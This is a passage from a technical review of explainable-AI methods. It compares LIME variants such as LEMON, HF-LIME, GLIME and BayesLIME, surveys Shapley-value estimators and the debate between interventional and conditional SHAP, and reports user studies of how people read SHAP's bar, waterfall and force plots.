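3. Place the copy at $z = x + r\,s$, where $x$ is the case.

The distance has the cumulative distribution

$$F(r)=\frac{\int_0^{r}K(t)\,t^{\,n-1}\,dt}{\int_0^{r_{\max}}K(t)\,t^{\,n-1}\,dt}$$

where $K$ is the kernel and $r_{\max}$ the largest distance allowed. The factor $t^{n-1}$ allows for the fact that there is more room further out, just as a bigger circle has a longer circumference. To draw a distance, LEMON picks a number $u$ between 0 and 1 at random and finds the $r$ for which $F(r)=u$. If the kernel is flat, this gives $r=r_{\max}\,u^{1/n}$. With 13 features, half of the copies then lie in the outermost 5 per cent of the permitted distance, so even a sampler that never leaves the neighbourhood spends most of its effort near the edge.

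To compare LEMON with LIME, Collaris, Gajane and colleagues used LIME's bell-shaped kernel, $K(r)=\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. (The 2 also appears in LIME's software and only rescales the width.) A bell curve has no outer limit, so they cut it off at the distance that encloses a share $p$ of the copies, which they set at 99.9 per cent:

$$r_{\max}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\Gamma^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{n}{2},\,(1-p)\,\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac{n}{2}\right)\right)}$$

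$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, and $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard software can compute. LEMON then fits an ordinary linear surrogate, weighting every copy equally.

On the artificial box and ball, LEMON stayed close to the right answer however many features there were. For real data nobody knows the right answer, so the team measured how far the surrogate's predictions $g$ strayed from the model's predictions $f$ on $m$ = 50,000 new points around each case:

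$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z_i)\bigr)^2}$$

A comparison of LEMON with LIME used three tabular datasets (on wine, diabetes and breast cancer), three kinds of model and six kernel widths. LEMON had a smaller error than LIME in all 54 combinations, and on average its error was 50.8 per cent lower.

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues gave LEMON as their example of visualisation researchers upgrading an algorithm. Its first author, Dennis Collaris, took a doctorate in Jack van Wijk's visualisation group at Eindhoven University of Technology. According to TU/e's *With self-learning models, prediction can be explained*, the thesis was about interactive visualisation, and the supervisors were van Wijk and Mykola Pechenizkiy, a machine-learning researcher. Both supervisors are also among LEMON's five authors. The paper offers no new chart. It is good evidence that someone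 trained in visualisation can improve the computation, although Collaris worked with a machine-learning researcher.

Knab and colleagues seem to have missed the LEMON paper. Their list of 48 variants doesn't include it, though it does include ExplainExplore, an interactive tool by Collaris and van Wijk.

### HF-LIME: letting the surrogate bend

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, kept LEMON's sampling and replaced the straight line. They presented the result, HF-LIME (for "high-fidelity"), at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2026. Its surrogate comes from a statistical method of 1991 called multivariate adaptive regression splines, which joins straight pieces end to end:

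$$g(z)=\beta_0+\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\beta_q\,h_q(z)$$

Each $h_q$ is a *hinge*, such as $\max(0,\,z_j-t)$ or $\max(0,\,t-z_j)$, or a product of hinges. A hinge is zero on one side of the value $t$ and rises steadily on the other. The method chooses the features and the values of $t$ by testing which ones improve the fit.

Shrestha and colleagues repeated LEMON's test on five tabular datasets, adding one on credit and one on liver patients. On average, LEMON's error was 47 per cent lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65 per cent lower. On the wine data, with a naive Bayes classifier and LIME's default kernel width, the errors were 0.652 for LIME, 0.303 for LEMON and 0.245 for HF-LIME. LEMON had a smaller error than HF-LIME in two of the 90 combinations, but HF-LIME never had a larger error than LIME.

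These figures measure how well the surrogate predicts, but the reader sees its attributions. The two are closely tied in a linear surrogate, whose coefficients are the attributions, but less so in one built from hinges. Suppose each extra square metre adds 2 to a house's price up to 100 square metres and 1 after that. In hinges, the price is the price at 100 square metres, plus 1 times $\max(0,\text{area}-100)$, minus 2 times $\max(0,100-\text{area})$. HF-LIME takes each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and then aggregates the contributions for each feature. If that means adding them up, area gets 1 − 2 = −1. Its bar would then point the wrong way, since more space always raises the price, even though the surrogate predicts perfectly. Shrestha and colleagues did not test the attributions separately, and someone would have to work out what a bar should represent in HF-LIME before drawing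 it.

### Did the test favour the new methods?

The 50,000 test points come from the same kind of sampling that LEMON and HF-LIME train on, while LIME trains on copies drawn differently. The test is still legitimate. Its points are new, so a surrogate can't score well by memorising its training copies, and if the kernel defines the region being explained, the surrogate should be tested there.

But a wide kernel defines a region that extends far beyond the data. At the default width, the test points for the breast-cancer table were on average almost five times as far from the case as the real patients were. LIME had drawn its copies at about the scale of the real data, so its surrogate had to extrapolate to inputs that no real patient would have. Such extrapolation can produce large errors. On the wine data, LIME's error was 0.652, whereas a surrogate that always returned 0.5 could not have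 an error above 0.5, because the classifier's output is a probability.

If extrapolation explains much of the gap, LEMON's advantage should be smallest when the test region is about as wide as the region that LIME samples, which happens at a kernel width of about 1. Shrestha and colleagues' results bear this out when averaged separately for each width:

| Kernel width | LEMON's error, compared with LIME's | HF-LIME's error, compared with LIME's |
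|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% lower | 78% lower |
| 0.3 | 48% lower | 69% lower |
| 0.5 | 39% lower | 61% lower |
| 1 | 21% lower | 42% lower |
| LIME's default (2.25 to 4.24) | 56% lower | 64% lower |
| 4 | 69% lower | 76% lower |

LEMON's gains matter most at the narrow widths, where the test points are plausible neighbours and LIME has too few copies near the case, the fault LEMON was designed to correct. The gains at the default width and above mostly show that LIME's surrogate fails in places where nobody needs it. The overall average gain of 47 per cent combines the two. HF-LIME's error is on average 32 per cent lower than LEMON's, and this comparison is less open to the same objection because both methods sample in the same way.

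Even at narrow widths, the test relies on the same assumption as LEMON's sampling, that every direction is equally likely. LEMON's copies therefore ignore dependencies between features, a weakness that *Regional Explanations* (2026) also lists for LIME. Collaris, Gajane and colleagues suggest drawing copies according to the density of real cases near the one being explained, but leave this for future work. Scoring every method on real neighbouring cases would also make the test more neutral.

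### GLIME and BayesLIME

Machine-learning researchers had much the same idea within months of LEMON. GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, also moves the weights into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial, the version closest to LIME, keeps each patch of a photograph with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and weights all copies equally. With unlimited copies it would give the same answer as LIME, and Tan and colleagues proved that far fewer are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. In their experiments, GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies, while LIME was still unstable with 2,000.

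This result is less impressive at the default width of 0.25, where, according to the formula, GLIME-Binomial removes a patch about once in nine million draws. Making 400 copies of a photograph with 40 patches takes only 16,000 draws, so almost certainly every "altered" copy would be identical to the original. The regression then couldn't tell the patches apart and would give them all the same score every time, making the explanation stable but useless. This objection doesn't apply at larger widths, where GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer copies than LIME.

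Another version, GLIME-Gauss, avoids the problem by adding a little random noise to the photograph, so every copy differs from the original but stays close to it. It was also stable with 200 to 400 copies, and its surrogate fitted better than LIME's, whose $R^2$ was close to zero at the default width. Part of the improvement comes from measuring something different, since GLIME-Gauss measures how the model responds to noise and LIME measures how it responds to missing patches. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) says GLIME only partly solves instability.

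BayesLIME, by Slack and colleagues, leaves LIME's attributions unchanged and calculates how uncertain they are. It treats each coefficient as unknown and reports a range that should contain it with, say, 95 per cent probability. To check the ranges, the team computed them from 100 copies and then ran LIME with 10,000 copies to get a value close to its final answer. Across two tables and several sets of images, the ranges contained that value between 91 and 97 per cent of the time, close to the intended 95 per cent.

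The method can also estimate how many more copies a user needs. After a first batch of $S$ copies, the number still required for a range of width $W$ is

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,\bigl[W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\bigr]^2}-S$$

where $s^2$ is the surrogate's weighted squared error so far, $\bar{\pi}$ is the copies' average weight, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ depends on the chosen level of confidence (1.96 for 95 per cent). Halving the width of the range therefore takes four times as many copies in total. The requirement varies greatly from case to case. For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, it ran from 200 copies to 5,000 at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones, so any fixed default will be wasteful for some cases and inadequate for others.

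Slack and colleagues also had their method choose the copies about which the surrogate was least certain. With this addition, BayesLIME and a similar version of SHAP were on average 53 per cent more stable than the originals when the case changed slightly.

BayesLIME is the most useful of these variants to a chart designer, because each bar can show a range. But the range covers only the uncertainty from random sampling, not the choice of kernel width, which could reverse a symptom's estimated effect in the invented sickness score. With enough copies, BayesLIME would give a narrow range around either estimate. Slack and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for curved models, which a linear surrogate will misdescribe however many copies it is fitted to.

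### Comparing the variants with one another

Most of these papers compare a new method with plain LIME and little else. Knab and colleagues found that half of the variants in their survey had no public code, which makes them hard to include in a comparison. They also observed that authors tend to pick measures on which their own method does well.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos have come closest to a general benchmark. They ran ten published variants on eight tables, along with plain LIME and their own method, NDT-LIME. Its surrogate is a decision tree with softened splits, so that the prediction changes gradually where an ordinary tree would jump. These are the averages over the eight tables for some of the methods:

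| Method | Main change to LIME | Faithfulness ($R^2$) | Stability (cosine similarity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LIME | None | 0.51 | 0.994 |
| DLIME | Uses a cluster of real cases in place of random copies | 0.48 | 1.000 |
| OptiLIME | Searches for the best kernel width | 0.51 | 0.980 |
| GLIME | Draws copies closer to the case | 0.66 | 0.994 |
| NDT-LIME | Uses a softened decision tree as the surrogate | 0.75 | 0.955 |

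DLIME removes LIME's randomness but is slightly less faithful than plain LIME. *Is this the Right Neighborhood?* warns that a stable explanation may still misrepresent the model around the case. Tuning the kernel width made almost no difference to the average fit, while better sampling and a more flexible surrogate both helped. For tables like these, researchers who want better explanations should therefore focus less on stability, where plain LIME has little left to gain, and more on how LIME samples perturbed copies of the case and on the linear surrogate it fits to them.

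The ranking of methods is less certain, because Bouyahia and Kalogeratos implemented several of the competitors themselves, tested them against their own method, and left out LEMON and HF-LIME. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On a table of house sales in Ames, Iowa, with 80 features, GLIME scored 0.913, plain LIME 0.865 and NDT-LIME only 0.713. On the handwritten digits, NDT-LIME's stability dropped to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that lower stability doesn't make the method worse, because a more flexible surrogate can pick up different details on each run. Getting two different explanations for the same case would still be awkward for a doctor.

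### What readers gained

The LEMON, HF-LIME and NDT-LIME papers report no tests with readers. Tan and colleagues ran a small study in which people rated LIME's and GLIME's explanations of the same images from 1 to 5, with ten participants in each of two parts. When the model was right, participants rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME scored 3.37 against LIME's 2.96. When the model was wrong, they rated how far the explanation helped them see why, and GLIME scored 3.42 against LIME's 2.33. The second result is encouraging, but the study didn't check whether participants had correctly identified the model's mistake. The first could mislead, since a model may be right for reasons that no person would find intuitive.

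Slack and colleagues hid the parts of handwritten digits that LIME or BayesLIME had marked as most important, then asked 31 people with a background in computer science to guess the digit. People guessed wrong 30.7 per cent of the time when BayesLIME had chosen the parts and 25.7 per cent when LIME had. This suggests that the parts BayesLIME chose matter more to people trying to recognise the digit. It doesn't show that they matter more to the model, and the researchers didn't ask participants to interpret an explanation.

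Knab and colleagues found no standard procedure for user studies in research on LIME. In some studies, people interact with explanations, and in others they only choose the one they prefer. A more useful study would show one group LIME's bar charts and another group LEMON's, ask both what the model would predict if a certain feature changed, and count the correct answers. For HF-LIME, it would also have to test whether people can understand a nonlinear surrogate. Reducing the error from 0.652 to 0.245 improves the surrogate, but its value to readers will remain unknown until someone runs such a study.

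## How far has changing SHAP's algorithm improved its explanations?

SHAP has no kernel width to tune because the Shapley formula fixes its weights. Many researchers have instead looked for faster or more accurate ways to estimate the same Shapley values, and their estimates are now very good. Others have changed the values being estimated, mainly by changing how SHAP fills in features it treats as unknown, and they still disagree about which version is right.

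### Estimating the same values with fewer evaluations

The number of subsets in an exact calculation doubles with every added feature, and with 101 features it exceeds $10^{30}$. Evaluating each subset can also require many predictions, since SHAP usually averages the model's output over a sample of background cases.

Kernel SHAP therefore runs its regression on a random sample of subsets. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, describe two tricks that make Kernel SHAP much more accurate. The first is to avoid drawing the same subset twice. The second, *paired sampling*, is to evaluate each subset together with its complement, which contains all the features the subset leaves out.

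Researchers used paired sampling for years before anyone could fully explain why it works. The earlier house-price example shows the reason. The house with a garden and a station costs 320 and its opposite, with neither, costs 200, a difference of 120. The house with only a garden costs 250 and its opposite, with only a station, costs 230, a difference of 20. Half the sum of 120 and 20 is 70, the garden's Shapley value, and half their difference is 50, the station's. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues proved in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) that Shapley values depend only on the differences within pairs, however many features there are. Paired sampling filters out everything else, which would otherwise add noise.

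Tree SHAP calculates Shapley values for decision trees exactly, without sampling, even for models that add up hundreds of trees. Each leaf of a tree contributes to the result through a product with one factor per feature, and a computer can sum these products over all subsets of features without listing each subset. Researchers can also use the exact values to test estimators meant for other models.

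Musco and Witter used it in this way to test their own estimator, Leverage SHAP, which changes the odds of drawing each subset. Kernel SHAP favours very small and very large subsets. With ten features, it draws a subset of one feature about 20 per cent of the time and a subset of five about 7 per cent. Leverage SHAP first picks a size at random, with equal odds for every size, and then picks a subset of that size. These odds match the subsets' *leverage scores*, a standard measure of how much each row of data matters to a regression. The table gives the average squared error, relative to the squared size of the true attributions, when each method could make ten evaluations per feature:

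| Data | Kernel SHAP without the two tricks | Kernel SHAP in the SHAP package | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Across all eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about 50 per cent lower than the package version's. Because the errors are squared, the attributions themselves were typically about 30 per cent closer to the truth. On three of the four datasets in the table, the two older tricks reduced the error by a larger factor than the new sampling did.

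Leverage SHAP also comes with a guarantee. With $n$ features, it needs a number of evaluations proportional to $n\log(n/\delta)+n/(\epsilon\delta)$ to ensure, with probability $1-\delta$, that

$$\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where $\phi$ is the list of true Shapley values, $\tilde\phi$ the estimate, and $\epsilon$ the tolerance chosen by the user. The number $\gamma$ depends on the model. It compares the error of the best additive fit with how much the attributions differ from one another. For the house it is 4, and without the interaction between garden and station it would be 0. The guarantee is therefore weakest for models with strong interactions, and in Musco and Witter's experiments accuracy did fall as $\gamma$ rose.

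Later work has given Kernel SHAP guarantees too. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), on the order of $n\log^2 n$ evaluations are enough for Leverage SHAP and $n\log^4 n$ for Kernel SHAP. Both figures are upper bounds on the number needed, so they don't prove that Kernel SHAP needs more evaluations than Leverage SHAP.

The newest estimators are designed to model the interactions. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to Kernel SHAP's regression, but the number of possible terms grows quickly. OddSHAP keeps only the kinds of term that can affect Shapley values, and uses decision trees to find the important ones. Fumagalli and colleagues, who designed OddSHAP, compared eleven estimators on eight problems, with about 100 evaluations per feature. OddSHAP had the smallest error on the four problems with 60 or more features,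 but other estimators beat it on each of the four smaller problems. On a crime dataset with 101 features, its average squared error was 0.13, against 0.75 for Leverage SHAP.

All these methods set their rules for drawing subsets before evaluating any. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that chooses subsets as it runs. After each evaluation, it picks the pair that should most reduce its uncertainty about the Shapley values. Across 14 problems, it matched OddSHAP's average accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. Choosing takes time, so OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner when each evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG is faster when each takes a tenth of a second or more. Excluding evaluation time, ShapleyOG finishes a run on the crime data in less than a minute, while an earlier adaptive method needed 18 hours.

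For neural networks on small tables, *Verified SHAP* (2026) can even determine Shapley values with certainty. It calculates a lower and an upper limit that are guaranteed to contain each value, and narrows them until they meet. On three datasets, neither Kernel SHAP nor a more recent estimator could match its accuracy within the computer's memory. A single run of either estimator is much faster, but doesn't show how far off the result may be. A chart designer could draw the limits from *Verified SHAP* as error bars.

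Algorithm designers have made the clearest progress in estimation, because everyone agrees on the right answer and can measure how far an estimate is from it. They made this progress without studying readers. But all these methods assume a definition of the model's output when only some features are known.

### A feature the model never uses

Suppose a model prices houses at 200 + 100a, where a is 1 for a house with a garden and 0 for one without. The data also record whether each house has a shed, but the model ignores that column. Half the houses have both a garden and a shed, and the other half have neither. The model prices a house with both at 300. How much of that price is due to the shed?

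*Interventional* SHAP fills in unknown features from all the background houses, and *conditional* SHAP only from those that agree with this one on the known features. They give these average prices:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 250 |
| Garden | 300 | 300 |
| Shed | 250 | 300 |
| Both | 300 | 300 |

The two versions differ only when the shed alone is known. In these data a house with a shed always has a garden, so conditional SHAP raises the expected price to 300. As a result, interventional SHAP assigns 50 to the garden and 0 to the shed, while conditional SHAP assigns 25 to each. Both results are exact, so a better estimator would not make them agree.

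The example comes, with different numbers, from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who consider the conditional result a mistake. They argue that an explanation of a model should treat the model's inputs as causes and its output as their effect. Setting one input to a new value leaves the other inputs unchanged, even if the corresponding features are correlated in the real world. Averaging over the unconditional background data describes this kind of intervention and requires no knowledge of what causes what in the real world. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider the interventional version, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, to be the correct one.

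Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argued in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that Kernel SHAP's explanations can be very wrong because it assumes that features are independent. They kept Kernel SHAP's regression but changed how it fills in missing features. When up to three features are known, their most accurate method gives more weight to training cases that are similar in those features. When more are known, it assumes that the features jointly follow a bell curve. In a simulation with ten dependent features, the average error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 0.199 for this method.

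Tree SHAP's error in the same simulation was 1.181, although its calculations are exact. The version that Aas and colleagues tested estimates conditional averages from the shares of training cases that reach each leaf. This captures only part of the dependence between features, so an exact calculation can still approximate the desired quantity poorly. The SHAP package's tree explainer has since switched to the interventional version.

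Each camp also ran experiments in which its own version was more accurate, but each measured accuracy against the quantity its version was designed to compute. Aas and colleagues measured errors from the true conditional values. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what interventional SHAP calculates. The experiments show how well each version computes its own quantity, but not which quantity is better.

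The choice can matter a lot in practice. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. They sorted related features into 12 groups and added up the attributions in each, so that a chart would have fewer bars. For one customer, the group that raised the risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. Grouping related features, though a sensible change to the display, didn't remove the disagreement between the methods. This case doesn't show which explanation was better, because nobody knows the true conditional values for real data.

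Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the decision a catch-22. Interventional SHAP has to run the model on impossible cases, such as a house with a shed and no garden. If the model wasn't trained on such cases, its predictions for them may be arbitrary, and these predictions affect the explanation. Dishonest developers could exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations didn't reveal the discrimination.

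Conditional SHAP avoids impossible cases, but someone has to model how all the features depend on one another. Its results also depend on which columns are in the table. If the background data has all four kinds of house in equal numbers, the earlier house with a garden and a station gets 40 for the garden and 30 for the station. If the table contains a second, identical column for the station, conditional SHAP gives the garden 41.7 and each station column 14.2. The station's bar shrinks by more than half, though the houses and their prices are the same.

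Still, an auditor may have good reason to want SHAP to credit a feature the model never uses. If a lender's model ignores race but uses postcodes that indicate it, interventional SHAP gives race exactly zero. Conditional SHAP can reveal the link by giving race a nonzero value, if the auditor includes race among the features. That value would mislead someone trying to find out which column causes a fault in the model's output.

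*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes interventional SHAP as true to the model and conditional SHAP as true to the data, and concludes that neither is right in general. This seems the most sensible position, because the objections to each version are mostly about using it for the wrong purpose.

Some repairs are meant to avoid the choice. Kumar and colleagues describe a method by Frye and others that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If people build sheds because they have gardens, the garden comes first and gets all 50, even in the conditional version. But someone must know the causes, and assuming that people have gardens because they build sheds would give all 50 to the shed.

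Salih and colleagues propose adjusting SHAP's ranking of features afterwards, by repeatedly removing the top feature, retraining the model and seeing how the ranking changes. With data from a survey of airline passengers, this moved ease of online booking from fifteenth place to fifth. The new ranking may better reflect what matters to passengers, but it draws on retrained models and no longer describes the one that made the predictions.

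### What an attribution cannot tell you about small changes

People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score equal to $2-(x-1)^2$, in a population where $x$ follows a bell curve centred on 0. The average score is 0. A person with $x=1$ has the maximum score of 2, and SHAP attributes all of it to $x$. The attribution is large and positive, but raising $x$ would lower the score.

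The same result can arise without a curved formula. Suppose a model prices houses by floor area alone, and the background data contain equal numbers of houses with 50 and 100 square metres. If the model prices them at 200 and 300, the baseline is 250 and the larger house's area gets an attribution of 50. The attribution is the same whether the price rises, falls or stays flat between 95 and 105 square metres, because SHAP uses the model's prices only at 50 and 100. If the model priced the smaller house at 400 instead, the attribution would be −50, again regardless of how the price changes near 100.

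In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved a general version of this. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up as SHAP's do. It is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the models' separate attributions. Exact SHAP meets both conditions. LIME generally isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

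The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a rich family of functions, such as those made of many straight pieces. For any number and any way the output could respond to a feature near the case, some model in the family responds in that way, and every complete and linear method gives the feature exactly that number.

Suppose a borrower sees that income has an attribution of +50 and wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. Some models with this attribution would raise the borrower's score if income rose slightly, and others would lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that if the borrower knows nothing else about the model, a test based on the attribution can do no better than random guessing.

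This result covers the worst case, and doesn't mean that SHAP's sign is wrong half the time in practice. Knowing more about the model can also help. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so a positive attribution for an above-average income means that more income helps. Anyone with access to the model can also answer the borrower's question without SHAP, by raising the income a little and running the model again.

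*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features. This result supports Aas and colleagues' idea of presenting related features together, although the theorem concerns what the algorithm computes, not only how the chart adds up the numbers.

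### Can SHAP rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one?

Huang and Marques-Silva, who study logical explanations of models, have argued that even exact Shapley values mislead people about which features matter. They call a feature *relevant* if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any of the rule's conditions were removed.

This can conflict with SHAP. Suppose a lender approves everyone except people who have debts and no job, and an applicant has both a job and debts. The job alone guarantees approval, and no irreducible rule includes the debts, so they are irrelevant. If all four combinations of job and debts are equally common in the background data, three quarters of applicants get approved, including everyone with a job but only half of those with debts. SHAP therefore gives the job 3/8 and the debts −1/8.

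*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports cases with more serious conflicts. A relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero, an irrelevant one can score higher than a relevant one, and both can happen in the same explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with arbitrarily many features. It doesn't establish how common such functions are, so users can't tell from the proof how often to expect the problem.

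One reply is that SHAP was never meant to measure relevance in this sense. The −1/8 correctly answers a question about averages, because learning that someone has debts makes approval less likely when their job is unknown. But it is the wrong answer for an applicant who asks which facts secured the loan. The conflict is real, but "refutation" is too strong unless everyone who uses SHAP is asking the applicant's question.

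Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different measure, based on contrastive explanations, which identify the features that could alter the decision if they changed. They expect the measure to be quick to compute for some models, such as decision trees. For this applicant, it would identify the job, since losing that job would lead to a refusal.

Another possible correction keeps the Shapley formula and changes only the value function. A set of known features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. The job then gets 1 and the debts get 0, and no irrelevant feature can get credit. This works well for yes-or-no decisions but badly for prices. Only the garden and the station together guarantee a price of exactly 320, so each would get one half. The reader would no longer learn that the garden adds more than the station.

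### Choosing the quantity for the task

Better estimators reduce the noise from sampling subsets, but they can't decide whether a shed that the model ignores deserves credit, or whether a positive bar should mean that more of the feature would help. For the house with a garden and a shed, priced at 300, different questions have different correct answers:

| What the reader wants to know | What to compute | Garden | Shed |
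|---|---|---|---|
| Which columns does the model use? | Interventional SHAP | 50 | 0 |
| What does each fact reveal about the model's price? | Conditional SHAP | 25 | 25 |
| What would removing this feature alone do to the price? | The model's price without it | −100 | 0 |
| Which facts guarantee this price? | Irreducible rules | Sufficient alone | Irrelevant |

The difference between the first two rows is large compared with current estimation errors. On the scale Musco and Witter use, switching from the interventional to the conditional answer here amounts to an error of 0.5, while the SHAP package's Kernel SHAP averaged 0.0231 on the Communities data, its worst result. Few real features go together as perfectly as this garden and shed, so the gap will usually be smaller. But for strongly related features, choosing the right quantity to estimate is likely to matter more than halving the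 sampling error again.

Algorithm designers can compute any of these quantities, but they can't work out from the mathematics which one a reader needs. A valuer checking the program for faults needs the first row, and an owner thinking of paving over the garden needs the third. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 59 per cent of respondents had used explanations to understand patterns in data and 53 per cent to debug models, so some must have done both. Conditional SHAP suits understanding patterns better and interventional SHAP suits debugging better, yet both produce the same kind of bar chart. Someone has to find out what the reader is trying to do before choosing the value function, and should then label the chart with the question its bars answer.

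## Do SHAP's charts help people read its numbers?

Even if algorithm designers agreed on which Shapley values to compute and computed them exactly, people would still have to read them off a chart. The SHAP package can draw the same values in several ways, so researchers can change only the chart and test whether readers do better.

### Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots

Collaris and colleagues did this with house prices. They trained a model on 1970s census data from Boston, using 12 features such as the crime rate and the number of rooms, and explained its predicted prices for two randomly chosen houses. Their 267 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each person saw two of the three charts at random, one for each house, and the researchers varied which came first.

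With each chart, participants answered nine questions. Two were about importance (which feature contributed most?), four about whether features pushed the price up or down, and three about additivity, such as the combined effect of two features. Waterfall and force plots both trace a path from the baseline to the prediction, so Collaris and colleagues expected them to do better than bar charts. Their regression implies these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant, averaged over first and second viewings:

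| Questions about | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

For the force plot, the coefficient on the importance questions was −0.74. It is a difference in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With a bar chart the log-odds were 1.94, so with a force plot they were

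$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=1.94-0.74=1.20,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.20}}\approx 0.77$$

The force plot lowered the odds of a right answer from about 7 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. With it, a typical reader made one more mistake in every ten questions about which features mattered most. People also took longer to answer those questions.

Collaris and colleagues found that the force plot did worst when people saw it first, and suggest that working through another chart beforehand helped them understand it. In the regression, this improvement is clear only for additivity. The estimate for importance is in the opposite direction, but too imprecise to mean much. The force plot is also the only one of the three charts that runs horizontally, so the problem may be partly its layout rather than the idea of opposing forces.

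None of the differences between waterfall plots and bar charts was significant on first viewing, but this doesn't prove that the two are equally good. On the importance questions, given the margin of error, the true figure for the waterfall plot could be anywhere from 83 to 92 per cent, against 87 for the bar chart. On second viewing, the waterfall plot did slightly better on direction and additivity. That may matter in practice, because people who use SHAP at work soon become familiar with its charts, and a 25-minute session can't show the effect of months of practice.

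SHAP's default designs also break some conventions. The waterfall plot reads from bottom to top, and the force plot puts features that raise the prediction on the left, where most charts would put them on the right. In a follow-up with 279 new participants, Collaris and colleagues flipped the waterfall plot to read from top to bottom and swapped the sides of the force plot. Neither change brought a notable improvement. Scores on the importance questions were slightly lower than before, even for the unchanged bar chart, so the new participants are a more likely cause than the new designs. The force plot's scores seemed to move somewhat closer to those of the other charts, but this could have been due to chance.

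Across all 546 participants, neither experience with charts nor knowledge of AI made people noticeably better at reading any particular type of chart, although the team had also expected experts to get more out of the complicated ones. Those who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower. Participants rated their own skills, and a sample of graduates leaves out many of the people who struggle most with charts. Still, Collaris and colleagues had good reason to recommend avoiding force plots, and they were right to be tentative in preferring bar charts to waterfall plots.

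For the division of labour, the result is awkward. Specialists in visualisation repaired the most obvious faults in the display, and readers hardly benefited.

### Questions the bars cannot answer

One of the nine questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", because a Shapley value doesn't show the effect of a small change. Yet 91 per cent of participants said that the price would rise or fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that many relied on common sense, such as the idea that more crime must lower house prices. The model may not follow that pattern, even if prices in Boston do.

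Rearranging the bars could not have fixed this, because the numbers don't contain the answer. A caption could have warned readers, but its writer would need to know what Shapley values leave out.

Some of the additivity questions have a subtler problem because participants may get credit for being wrong about the model. One asked participants to pick features that, "if considered by the model", would put the price above a given amount. The expected answer presumably comes from adding the bars to the baseline, but that sum can differ from the model's price. For a house with only a station, the sum was 250 and the model's price was 230. Someone who says that the station alone takes the price above 240 has therefore read the chart correctly but is wrong about the model.

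### How data scientists read the charts

For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met at work, then built those problems into a table of American census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For instance, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values, and this made the predictions jump at 38.

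They gave the data and the model to 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, along with charts of its curves and scores. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the jump at 38. One GAM user saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

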